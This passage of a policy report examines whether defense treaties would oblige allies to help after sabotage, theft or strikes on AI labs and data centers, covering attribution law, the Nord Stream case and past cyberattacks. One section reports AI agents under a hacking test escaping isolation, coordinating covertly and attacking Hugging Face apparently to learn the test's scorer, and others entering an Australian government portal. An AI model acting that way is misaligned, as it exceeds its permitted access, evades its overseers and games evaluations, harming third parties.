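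### Labs that belong to more than one country

Ownership complicates the question more when the lab's owner, building and users are in different countries. The best starting point is where the damage happened, because the treaties refer to territory.

If a foreign state destroyed an American company's lab in Paris, France would be the victim and could ask for help under NATO's Article 5 or the EU's Article 42(7). The United States would owe help as France's ally, whoever owned the lab. If France chose not to ask, the United States would have a weak claim to act in its own defense. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice noted that one damaged tanker, "whatever its ownership", was not flying the American flag, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. American deaths would strengthen the US case, since Washington has long claimed a right to defend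 its citizens abroad, though many states dispute that right.

The same reasoning applies to the sites that, according to the American Security Project, OpenAI has built or planned in Norway and Japan under its Stargate program. Norway could invoke Article 5, and Japan could invoke Article V of its treaty with the United States.

An ally's company may instead train its models abroad. European labs have good reason to, because the EU hosts less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing and the United States about 75 percent, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If saboteurs destroyed a cluster in Texas that a French lab had rented, the United States would be the victim and France would owe it help, even though the French company had lost its model. If the cluster were in Sweden, where Mistral is building, Sweden would be the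 one to invoke Article 5. In both cases, France could still request consultations under Article 4.

France could try to claim that it was the direct victim. The Tallinn Manual finds no clear rule for property outside a state's territory. It would weigh the extent of the damage, whether the property was governmental or private, and whether the attacker chose it because of its nationality. Private ownership counts most heavily against the claim here, because France can't argue that the attack was on its territory.

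A cluster in a country without a US defense treaty has the least protection. One example is OpenAI's Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates, which Iran's military has publicly threatened. If the site were attacked, the Emirates could ask any state for help. The United States could lawfully agree, but it has no mutual defense treaty with the Emirates. France signed a defense agreement with the Emirates in 2009, so they might ask France for help too. The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad. Brookings warns that if training clusters become concentrated overseas, the United States may take on new commitments to defend them. The United States would have its own claim of self-defense if an attack killed American troops guarding the site, but not because of who owned the chips.

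An American lab might keep copies of its model weights in the United States, Ireland and Japan, because running models close to users shortens delays. If a foreign intelligence service stole the Irish copy, the intrusion would have happened in Ireland, which is not in NATO, but most of the loss would fall on the American company. Theft is not an armed attack, so neither government could demand armed help. The United States could still raise the matter with its NATO allies under Article 4.

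Wiping one copy would do little harm if the others survived. Wiping all of them in one night would harm three countries, each covered by a different treaty: NATO's for the United States, the EU's for Ireland and the US–Japan treaty for Japan. It is unclear whether the three could add their losses together to show that the attack was grave enough to trigger those treaties. The phrase "one or more of them" in NATO's Article 5 suggests that NATO members could combine theirs, but no treaty links all three countries.

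Finally, if a lab does military work, the state where it is located is still the victim and would use the same treaties, but it could more easily show that the attacker was targeting the state. The White House memorandum is evidence of this in the American case, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the military depends on.

Military work also raises the risk that a government misreads an intrusion. Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS warns that a hacker seeking only commercial secrets could appear to be scouting nuclear systems, and that the United States might then retaliate for an intrusion it would otherwise have let pass.

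The hardest case is a commercial data center abroad that serves another country's army, as Iran claimed the Bahrain site did. Bahrain could call a senior meeting under its 2023 agreement with the United States. The United States might also argue that Iran had attacked American forces by attacking computers they relied on. The Tallinn experts agreed that an attack on a government's own non-commercial facilities abroad qualifies as an armed attack, but a server that an army rents in Amazon's building is neither clearly a government facility nor clearly a private one.

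## Can covert sabotage be proved and pinned on a state?

The verdicts on the six cases were based on the assumption that a foreign state was responsible. Before asking its allies for help, a host government would have to discover that someone caused the failure on purpose, identify the people who did it, and show that a state is responsible for their actions under international law. After a missile strike, investigators can usually establish all three from the debris within days or weeks, but covert sabotage may leave too little evidence to establish any of them.

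### Recognizing sabotage

Most failures at a lab are accidental. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a training run on about 16,000 chips that stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. If an attacker made a cluster slightly less reliable, engineers would probably replace the parts and carry on.

Corrupted training data is even harder to recognize. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, lists several reasons why AI systems behave in ways their developers did not intend, including deliberate data poisoning and biased, incomplete or low-quality data. Any of these could produce the same bad answers. Developers also cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does, so they may be unable to trace a fault to the text that caused it. A lab with an untouched copy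 of its data could compare the two versions, but that would not reveal changes made before the lab collected the data.

Even a fire is weak evidence of sabotage at first. In September 2025 an accidental battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon took more than 600 public systems offline. Managers who have wasted $300 million on a failed training run would also have an obvious reason to blame a foreign intelligence service, even if it had done nothing.

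A government that only suspects sabotage can still ask for consultations under NATO's Article 4, but to invoke Article 5 it would need to know that an attack had taken place.

### Nord Stream: four years of looking for the culprit

On 26 September 2022, explosions tore open three of the four strands of the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Investigators soon knew it was sabotage because seismic stations had recorded explosions and the damage showed that the charges had been outside the pipes. Finding out who had put them there took much longer.

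Western suspicion over the Nord Stream explosions first fell on Moscow, though governments did not accuse it, and Vladimir Putin blamed the United States and Britain, according to DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone. German investigators kept investigating a sailing yacht, the *Andromeda*.

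*StB 60/25* (2025), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), sets out the evidence. A middleman chartered the yacht and insisted that it not carry the usual radio system for broadcasting its position. The crew kept no logbook, showed Polish border guards forged Bulgarian identity cards, and never reclaimed the deposit. In January 2023, investigators found traces of two military explosives below deck, the same two they had found on metal from the seabed. Polish border records led them to a forged Ukrainian passport, and an expert matched its photograph to the one in the genuine passport of Serhii Kuznietsov, an officer in a Ukrainian special forces unit.

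Kuznietsov denies involvement and says he was serving in Ukraine as an army captain at the time, according to UNN's *Nord Stream case* (2025). His lawyers told the trial court that four years of investigation had produced only circumstantial evidence.

The evidence for a state's involvement is more indirect. The BGH judges thought it highly probable that a foreign state had commissioned and directed the attack. They had no written order to rely on, so they inferred this from the military explosives, the official documents with false details, the skill of the team and the political aim of stopping Russian gas.

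Courts in three allied countries have treated the case differently. In October 2025 a Polish court refused to extradite another suspect, Volodymyr Zhuravlov. It found Germany's evidence insufficient and placed the act "in the context of the criminal and genocidal war" Russia was waging, according to Bereziuk in *German prosecutors have published charges against Kuznetsov*. A month later, Italy's highest court approved Kuznietsov's extradition. It saw no proof that he had a soldier's immunity, partly because no Ukrainian authority had officially called the explosions a military operation, according to Babel's *Підрив «Північних потоків». Прокуратура хотіла взяти в українця Сергія Кузнєцова зразки ДНК* (2025). The German judges accepted that he had probably acted for a state but still denied him immunity, ruling that it does not protect people who carry out covert state sabotage against another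 country.

German prosecutors filed charges over the Nord Stream blasts on 30 June 2026. They say Kuznietsov and six accomplices, all military personnel, acted "on the orders of state authorities in Ukraine" (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). Kyiv denies involvement, and its prosecutor general has proposed a joint investigation with Germany (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*).

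The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. Kuznietsov's lawyers asked the court to end it because Ukrainian secrecy rules kept him from speaking freely. Two of his former commanders had written that he was still bound to silence. The court refused the request, and the presiding judge said the commanders could have been involved themselves, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP*. The court has since scheduled hearings until at least mid-June 2027, according to the Russian tabloid Life.ru's *Суд по делу о подрыве «Северных потоков» продлится как минимум до июня* (2026). Zhuravlov has been in custody in Croatia since August 2026, awaiting extradition, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026).

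If the allies had acted on their first suspicions in 2022, they would have acted against Russia. German prosecutors now accuse a country that Germany arms. If an ally were asked for help a week after a lab was destroyed, it could reasonably cite this case when asking for more time.

The Nord Stream sabotage was also in some ways easier to investigate than an attack on a lab would be, because the saboteurs had to bring explosives to the pipelines by boat and left physical traces. Hackers who corrupted a data set would leave only computer records, and they might be able to delete or fake some of them.

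### When does a state answer for a saboteur?

Governments and courts rely on the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including its armed forces and intelligence services. Buchan notes that this responsibility is automatic, even when the organs exceed their authority.

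This rule matters in the Nord Stream case. *German court orders Nord Stream sabotage trial of former Ukrainian officer* (News, 2026) mentions media reports that Ukraine's army chief at the time, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, oversaw the operation without President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's knowledge. If the reports are true, Ukraine would still be responsible. But a soldier's rank is not enough by itself, because a state does not answer for what its soldiers do as private individuals. Bereziuk reports that Ukraine's human rights commissioner acknowledged that Kuznietsov was serving in the armed forces in September 2022, but that does not establish that anyone ordered him to do anything.

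People who hold no official position are harder to connect to a state. Under Article 8 of the 2001 text, a state is responsible for what they do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped choose their targets, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses of civilians. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

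The court reached a different conclusion about the attacks on Nicaragua's ports and oil installations. The CIA had hired Latin Americans to carry them out, and American agents planned, directed and supported the work. The judges held the United States responsible even though they had no evidence that any American soldier had taken part directly. A foreign intelligence service that recruited people online to burn down a data center would be in much the same position.

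Suppose an intelligence officer uses a messaging app to offer a man money to set fire to a particular substation outside Paris. Because the officer gave a specific instruction, the state is responsible for the fire, even if the man thinks he is working for a criminal gang. If a guard dies in the fire, the state is also responsible for the death, because it resulted from the act the state ordered. If the officer only paid the man to photograph the site, and he burned it on his own initiative, the state probably would not be responsible for the fire.

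In a harder, intermediate case, an officer might offer a reward for any damage to French AI companies and let whoever accepts choose the target, method and date. The offer encourages sabotage, but it is doubtful that the officer controls any particular attack. A careful intelligence service could choose this arrangement for that reason.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test in 1999, under which a state's "overall control" of an organized armed group is enough. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. The disagreement matters little in cases involving hired arsonists, because the tribunal still required specific instructions from the state for individuals who do not belong to an organized group.

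Police usually arrest the lowest-level recruit, who may know nothing about whoever hired them beyond a username and a payment. In May 2025, German authorities arrested two Ukrainians on suspicion of "intelligence activities for sabotage purposes", according to the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office's *Arrest on Suspicion of, Inter Alia, Intelligence Activities for Sabotage Purposes* (2025). Their nationality is not reliable evidence of who was behind them, since an intelligence service that wants to hide its role can recruit citizens of the country it wants blamed.

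A state can also become responsible for an act by adopting it afterward, as Iran did after students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. A state that hires arsonists so it can deny involvement is unlikely to do that. But the allies might accept a weaker link than the courts do. In 2001 they required proof only that the attacks on the United States had come from abroad, not that a government controlled the hijackers.

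### How sure must the allies be?

No treaty specifies how much evidence a state needs before it defends itself, but the International Court of Justice has demanded strong proof. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States showed that mines found in the area where a mine had damaged an American warship had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defense.

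Governments set themselves a lower standard. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that a state judges the facts for itself but that its conclusion must be reasonable under the circumstances. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* likewise judges a decision to use force by the information available at the time. The Dutch government is stricter. It wrote in 2019 that the burden of proof for self-defense against a cyberattack is heavy and that the state needs convincing proof of who is responsible.

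The outcome of a case about a lab could depend on which of these standards applies. The BGH judges needed only a strong suspicion against Kuznietsov to uphold his detention. Their finding that a state was very probably behind the attack might satisfy Egan's test, but it would not satisfy the court that decided *Oil Platforms*, whose judges would want evidence that ruled out other explanations.

States also say they don't have to publish their evidence. Egan took this position, as did Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, in 2018. One practical reason is that publishing an intercept would show the other side which of its channels is being monitored. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but that was a voluntary norm. A lab might also object to publication, since a full account of the break-in would describe its defenses.

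A government can share evidence with its allies in confidence, as the United States did before the North Atlantic Council confirmed in October 2001 that Article 5 applied to the September 11 attacks. But attribution remains a national decision in NATO, so after the lab's host government named a culprit, each of the other 31 members would decide for itself whether to believe it. A government that wanted to stay on good terms with the accused state could say that it was not yet convinced, and without public evidence its voters would have trouble judging whether it was sincere.

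Even the victim state's parliament may learn little about the investigation. In November 2026, the German government declined to tell members of parliament how it had followed up a Ukrainian request for legal assistance in the Nord Stream case, citing the confidentiality of criminal proceedings, according to *Nord Stream on Trial* (Teige, 2026).

### What delay does to self-defense

Force in self-defense has to stop or prevent an attack. Once the danger has passed, using force becomes a reprisal, which the UN General Assembly declared unlawful in 1970. In *Nicaragua*, the judges counted a delay of months against the United States.

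The rule allows some time for investigation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* considers how long a state needs to identify the attacker and prepare a response, as well as how much time has passed. The United States began bombing Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks of September 2001 and argued that it was preventing further attacks. In the Nord Stream investigation, the first arrest came after 35 months and charges after 45. An ally that bombed a naval base that long afterward could hardly claim to be defending Germany from the 2022 explosions.

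A host government would have a better argument if the attack were part of a continuing campaign. If investigators had taken a year to establish who burned down one French cluster, and the same service was still planting malicious code in others, France could say it needed to stop the next attack. Theft doesn't fit this argument well, because the intrusion is over, even though the rival may profit from the stolen model weights for years, and bombing the rival would not get the secret back.

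The longer a government waits to be sure who was responsible, the harder it becomes to show that force is still necessary. But if it acts within a week, it may strike the wrong country.

### When nobody gave the order

Investigators have usually been able to assume that a person or organization was behind an intrusion. That assumption failed in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Intruders attacked its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

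The evaluation group METR (2026) examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but the agents passed more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

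Hundreds of intruders working together could easily have looked to the defenders like a foreign intelligence service. Attribution took about a week because OpenAI had the records and was willing to check them and admit what they showed. A military laboratory in a hostile country might have similar records and keep them secret.

In another intrusion in 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, an American company, got into a government portal in Australia, which has a defense treaty with the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, so the intrusion would legally count as an act of the United States only if US officials had directed or controlled it, or if the US government later adopted it as its own. The United States might still have broken a separate duty if it knew that a company on its territory was harming another country and did nothing.

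To tell such an act from a state's, an ally would probably look first at what the intruder wanted. It would be odd for a spy to hunt for a test's scoring rules. A state would be the likelier explanation if the stolen model later turned up in a rival's products, or if the malicious code activated during a diplomatic crisis. The response of the agents' owner also helps, especially whether it shuts them down and opens its logs to outsiders.

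None of these signs is reliable. A state could use a commercial agent through a false account, or run a stolen copy of a model. Either way, the developer's records would show only part of what happened. The state could also order an attack and blame a runaway agent, and outsiders could not tell that excuse from an honest denial. Buchan adds that a third party can trick an AI system into attacking the wrong target, so the state that launched an agent may not be the one that caused it to do harm.

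If a state's own armed forces or intelligence service deployed the agent, the lack of an order would not by itself clear the state of responsibility. The agent is equipment, like a drone, and by Buchan's account the decision to deploy it is the state's act. It is harder to determine whether the state has broken the ban on force if it did not intend the result.

### Does a state answer for force its AI used by mistake?

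Buchan reports that most writers on the law governing the use of force think a breach requires intent, though they mean different things by "intent". He argues that a state should be responsible for force it caused, whether or not it meant to. The table applies each view to a foreign state's AI agent and assumes that the damage is serious enough to count as force.

| What a breach requires | Agent sent only to copy weights wipes the lab's storage | Agent sent to wreck one French lab wrecks another French lab | Agent sent to wreck a French lab wrecks a Belgian one |
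|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to use force against that target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Intent to use force against that country | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Intent to use force against anyone | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Causing the harm, without any intent | Breach | Breach | Breach |

Most of the few writers who examine intent closely require hostile intent toward the country that was hit. They note that threatening force requires intent, and that Article 2(4) bans threats in the same sentence as force. They also cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. China protested strongly but did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force, which suggests that it did not regard a mistake as a breach.

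Buchan reads the embassy case the other way. China said the bombing broke international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the UN Charter. He also notes that none of the recent national statements on cyber operations requires intent or negligence for a breach. Australia, like New Zealand, counts effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". The embassy case is weak evidence for either reading, because no state cited Article 2(4) and diplomats rarely choose their words to settle a legal theory. The cyber statements support Buchan better, although governments may not have considered runaway AI when they wrote them.

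Buchan's practical argument is stronger. If a breach required intent, a state could release a poorly tested agent into foreign networks and deny responsibility for the harm. The victim would also have to prove what the government had intended. Without an intent requirement, a state might be accused of using force because of a software fault. Buchan answers that it would be responsible only for harm it had caused, and that a long or weak chain of events between the operation and the harm would count against the claim. He also accepts that governments may prefer to settle genuine mistakes through diplomacy.

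Even if Buchan is right, an ally would not necessarily owe armed help. He is writing about the use of force, not armed attack, and after *Oil Platforms* the lack of any intended target would weaken a claim of armed attack. Force may also soon become unnecessary if the responsible government admits that the agent was its own, shuts it down and offers to pay for the damage, because the allies would then have no continuing attack to repel.

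## What have allies done after past cyberattacks and sabotage?

No government is known to have invoked a mutual defense treaty over a cyberattack or covert sabotage, though several could have. Between 2007 and 2025, hostile operations disrupted Estonia's banks, wiped thousands of computers at a film studio, cost shipping and drug companies billions of dollars, and set fire to parcels on their way to aircraft. Each time, the victims and their allies responded with measures short of collective defense. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine openly bombed data centers, but all three were already at war.

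### Estonia, 2007

In late April 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn, attackers flooded the country's websites with so much traffic that many stopped working. The attacks lasted about three weeks and affected parliament, ministries, newspapers and the two largest banks. One of the banks reportedly lost about $1 million, but the attacks destroyed no equipment.

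Estonia's foreign minister accused the Kremlin of the 2007 cyberattacks, but the defense minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, later acknowledged that he had no proof. Russia refused Estonia's request for legal assistance, and an Estonian court convicted one student and fined him about $1,600. Estonia could have asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty or tried to argue that Article 5 applied. Aaviksoo said at the time that no NATO defense minister would call a cyberattack a clear military action.

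The allies sent experts, and in 2008 NATO adopted its first cyber defense policy. That year Estonia and six other members also founded a cyber defense research center in Tallinn. No comparable attack on a member has since tested whether NATO would now invoke Article 5.

### Sony Pictures, 2014

The closest precedent for an attack on a private lab is the attack on Sony Pictures, a California film studio owned by the Japanese company Sony. On 24 November 2014, intruders who had already copied its emails, contracts and unreleased films began wiping its machines. Fortune magazine later reported that they erased 3,262 of its 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers. Sony put the cost of investigation and repair at $41 million for the financial year. An attack that stole a lab's model weights and then wiped its storage would follow the same pattern but cost much more.

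The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures 25 days after the attack came to light. The studio was about to release a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader, which gave the country an obvious motive. President Barack Obama said he did not consider the attack an act of war and called it "cyber vandalism". In January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten officials, and in 2018 it charged a North Korean programmer.

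The United States could have asked its NATO allies for consultations but did not. Japan condemned the attack, but its treaty with the United States does not cover California, and Japanese ownership of the studio did not change that.

### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware, hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, spread around the world within hours. It looked like ransomware, but it destroyed data that victims could not recover by paying. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The American drug company Merck lost about $870 million, more than the cost of Mistral's cluster near Paris.

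Within a day of the attack, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, repeated that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but no ally asked to invoke it. Lawyers at the Tallinn center concluded that the effects were not comparable to those of an armed attack. They suggested that the victims could consider countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, if they could show that a state was responsible. Almost eight months after the attack, the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and several others jointly blamed Russia's military. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018 and the EU did so in 2020. Later in 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

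Insurance companies were the readiest to describe NotPetya in military terms, and unlike governments, they had a financial reason to do so. Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action", but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

NotPetya is a strong precedent against treating economic loss alone as an armed attack. The malware cost companies in several NATO countries hundreds of millions of dollars each, yet NATO did not invoke its mutual defense clause. A lab that lost four months of work to similar malware would be asking its allies to act over less damage. The comparison is not exact, because Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine and the damage in Denmark and the United States was largely spillover. A lab that a foreign service had singled out would have a better argument that the harm was intended.

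### Albania, 2022

Albania is the only NATO member whose leader is known to have said it considered invoking Article 5 over a cyberattack. On 15 July 2022, attackers wiped and encrypted government systems and forced the state to take down the online portal to which it had recently moved about 95 percent of its public services. American investigators found that the intruders had been inside the network for about 14 months.

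Albania blamed Iran, which objected to an exiled Iranian opposition group living in Albania. On 7 September, Albania broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Prime Minister Edi Rama said that the systems were working again and that the attackers had not permanently destroyed any data. The North Atlantic Council declared its solidarity on 8 September, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry on 9 September. A second attack then disrupted the Albanian border police's computers.

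That October, Rama told Politico that his government had considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. He said he respected Albania's allies too much to tell them what to do. Invoking it would have put the question to 29 other governments, any of which could have argued that systems already restored were poor evidence of an armed attack. Albania needed no one's agreement to break off relations with Iran. The United States also sent a military cyber team, which spent about three months searching Albanian networks for Iranian intruders.

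A government hosting a damaged lab could expect the same kind of help, with quick statements and sanctions followed by specialists. But it would lose more than Albania did if the attack destroyed a training run or a cluster that no backup could replace.

### Arson, parcels and the Polish grid

Since 2024, European governments have blamed Russia for a series of fires that recruits set for small payments. In May 2024, a fire in Warsaw destroyed a shopping center with about 1,400 shops. That July, parcels sent from Vilnius with incendiary devices inside caught fire at shipping depots in Leipzig, near Warsaw and in Birmingham, and a fourth failed to ignite. Nobody died. Germany's domestic intelligence chief said the Leipzig parcel would have ignited in the air, and could have brought down the plane, if its connecting flight had not been delayed.

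Investigators in several countries traced the operations to people working for Russian military intelligence, and Moscow denied involvement. Poland closed the Russian consulates in Poznań, Kraków and Gdańsk, the last after an explosion on a railway line in November 2025. Courts sent recruits to prison, and the EU created a new set of sanctions for hybrid attacks. According to the New York Times, senior American officials privately warned their Russian counterparts after learning that the parcels might have been tests for starting fires on flights to North America. In public, the allies issued the North Atlantic Council's May 2024 statement on Russian sabotage, but they did not meet under Article 4 over the fires.

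These cases are the nearest precedents for hired agents setting fire to a data center. The Warsaw fire destroyed private property in a NATO country, as a fire at a lab would. Poland took a year to publicly blame Russia, and by then a request for armed help would have seemed odd.

On 29 December 2025, attackers broke into the controls of more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment and cut the farms' link to the grid operators, but the farms kept producing power. At the heating plant, security software stopped the attackers' data-wiping program. Poland's computer emergency team compared the operation to deliberate arson.

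The emergency team's evidence pointed to a group that Western governments link to Russia's FSB security service, while the security company ESET suspected a group from Russian military intelligence. The difference hardly matters for state responsibility, since both agencies are organs of the Russian state.

Prime Minister Donald Tusk used the attack on Poland's energy sites to press for a stricter cybersecurity law. Poland did not request Article 4 consultations over the attack, though it had done so less than four months earlier, when Russian drones entered its airspace. If the attack had succeeded, it could have left half a million people without heat in midwinter. The allies have yet to decide how much weight to give a failed cyberattack, and the same question would arise if a lab stopped an intruder just before its cooling system failed.

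### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A strike in Bahrain soon afterward damaged a third. The strikes caused structural damage, and AWS also reported power failures, fires, and water damage from firefighting. Banking apps failed across the Emirates, a ride-hailing service went down, and payment companies reported trouble, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran’s Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

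Accounts differ on how many of the three AWS data centers Iran attacked on purpose. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes all three as targets of drone strikes on 1 March. AWS said that drones directly hit the two in the Emirates, while the drone in Bahrain came down near its building. Just Security found it unclear whether that drone had narrowly missed the data center or been aimed at something else. AWS's count of two direct hits and one near miss is the best available because AWS could examine its own buildings, but it could not know what the drone in Bahrain was meant to hit.

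The second is what happened in Bahrain in April. AWS divides each region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. It lost a second Bahraini zone that month, and with it the whole region. The loss of that zone is well established, but sources disagree about the weapon. The Tony Blair Institute attributes the damage to drones, while Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* describes cruise missiles hitting the Bahraini site "months later" and Iranian state media claiming to have destroyed it. Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle site in the Emirates, but there is no comparable confirmation of that.

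Third, accounts differ on how much was permanently lost. Several say that AWS gave up on two facilities. In its 15 September update, however, AWS said it could not restore access to any of its Bahrain region, where the damage covered more than one zone, or to one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Tom's Hardware amended its article the next day to clarify that recovery work in the Emirates was continuing. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, describes the loss of customer data as permanent, but it affected only data that customers had not copied elsewhere. AWS had urged customers to move after the March strikes, and most in Bahrain did so before April.

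These were general cloud data centers, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model in them, but the strikes show how long physical damage can last. Six months after the first strikes, Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, could not say when either region would fully reopen. A lab with its only cluster in a single building would have been worse off than most of Amazon's customers, who could move their work elsewhere.

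### The threat to Stargate

In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 17 American companies, including Google, Meta and Apple, and the Emirati AI company G42 as potential targets, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. G42 is leading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI was expected to take about a fifth of the capacity. The campus includes Stargate UAE, which Iran has also explicitly threatened.

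The threat has affected planning even though the campus has not been hit. The Emirates are considering spreading the data centers across the country, putting some underground and building others to resist blasts. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September, more than a year after the announcement. Elsewhere in the Gulf, construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects has mostly continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

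Iran renewed its threats in October. In an interview, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, raised the possibility of attacks on data centers and undersea cables if war with the United States resumed, the Iranian agency Mehr reported in *Persian Gulf Internet, AI Infrastructures within Iran’s reach*. The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, then announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran accuses of aiding attacks on it. He warned governments as well as companies, which would make it harder to treat a later strike as a dispute with Amazon or OpenAI alone.

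### Did anyone invoke a Gulf defense commitment?

Bahrain could have invoked its 2023 agreement with the United States, and the United Arab Emirates could have invoked its 2009 agreement with France. Both countries also belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council, whose six members agreed in 2000 to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

No government is known to have invoked any of these over the data centers, most likely because doing so would have added nothing. American forces were already fighting Iran, and the data centers were a few buildings among the targets of hundreds of drones and missiles. A government that wanted more protection needed interceptors, which a legal finding about Amazon's property would not have supplied. In April, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar signed defense cooperation agreements with Ukraine, which has years of experience shooting down drones like Iran's.

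The Gulf strikes are weak evidence of whether a patron would go to war over a data center, because the United States had already entered the war and the attacker did not hide its identity. If Iran carried out its threat against Stargate in peacetime, the Emirates would have to ask for help over that strike alone, without an American treaty to cite.

### Russia and Ukraine

The Russian strikes took place mostly in September, though many reports appeared in October. According to the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, Russia destroyed a backup government data center in Kyiv in February 2022 but began systematic strikes on commercial data centers only in September 2026. The first of these caused little disruption, but strikes on 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Over the next three days, Russia hit several more sites and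 knocked television channels off the air.

*Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) lists at least six damaged Ukrainian data centers. The figure is approximate because some companies on the list rented space in buildings that others ran. MiroHost, for instance, had its equipment in a data center that a strike destroyed on 24 September, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. Accounts differ on whether Russia hit the provider Cosmonova on 25 or 26 September. The company reported two strikes and said the second put its data center out of operation.

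How much customers suffered depended largely on backups. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reported that a strike on 25 September damaged a Datagroup data center, while all the company's services kept running from other sites. Datagroup belongs to the French investor Xavier Niel, but France is not known to have treated the strike as an attack on itself. This fits the rule that the victim is the country where the damage happens.

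Ukraine responded with drone strikes on data centers of the internet company Yandex in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Its drones also hit a Sberbank site in Balakovo on 14 October and a site serving the social network VKontakte in St. Petersburg on 18 October, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters that Ukraine always responds "in kind".

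The Yandex strikes are the closest precedent so far for the sixth case, a drone or missile strike on a lab. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, more than twice that of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and two of them house the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Russia will struggle to replace the American Nvidia chips in these machines, but it is as much as three to five years behind the leading AI countries, so the strikes will hardly affect the global AI race.

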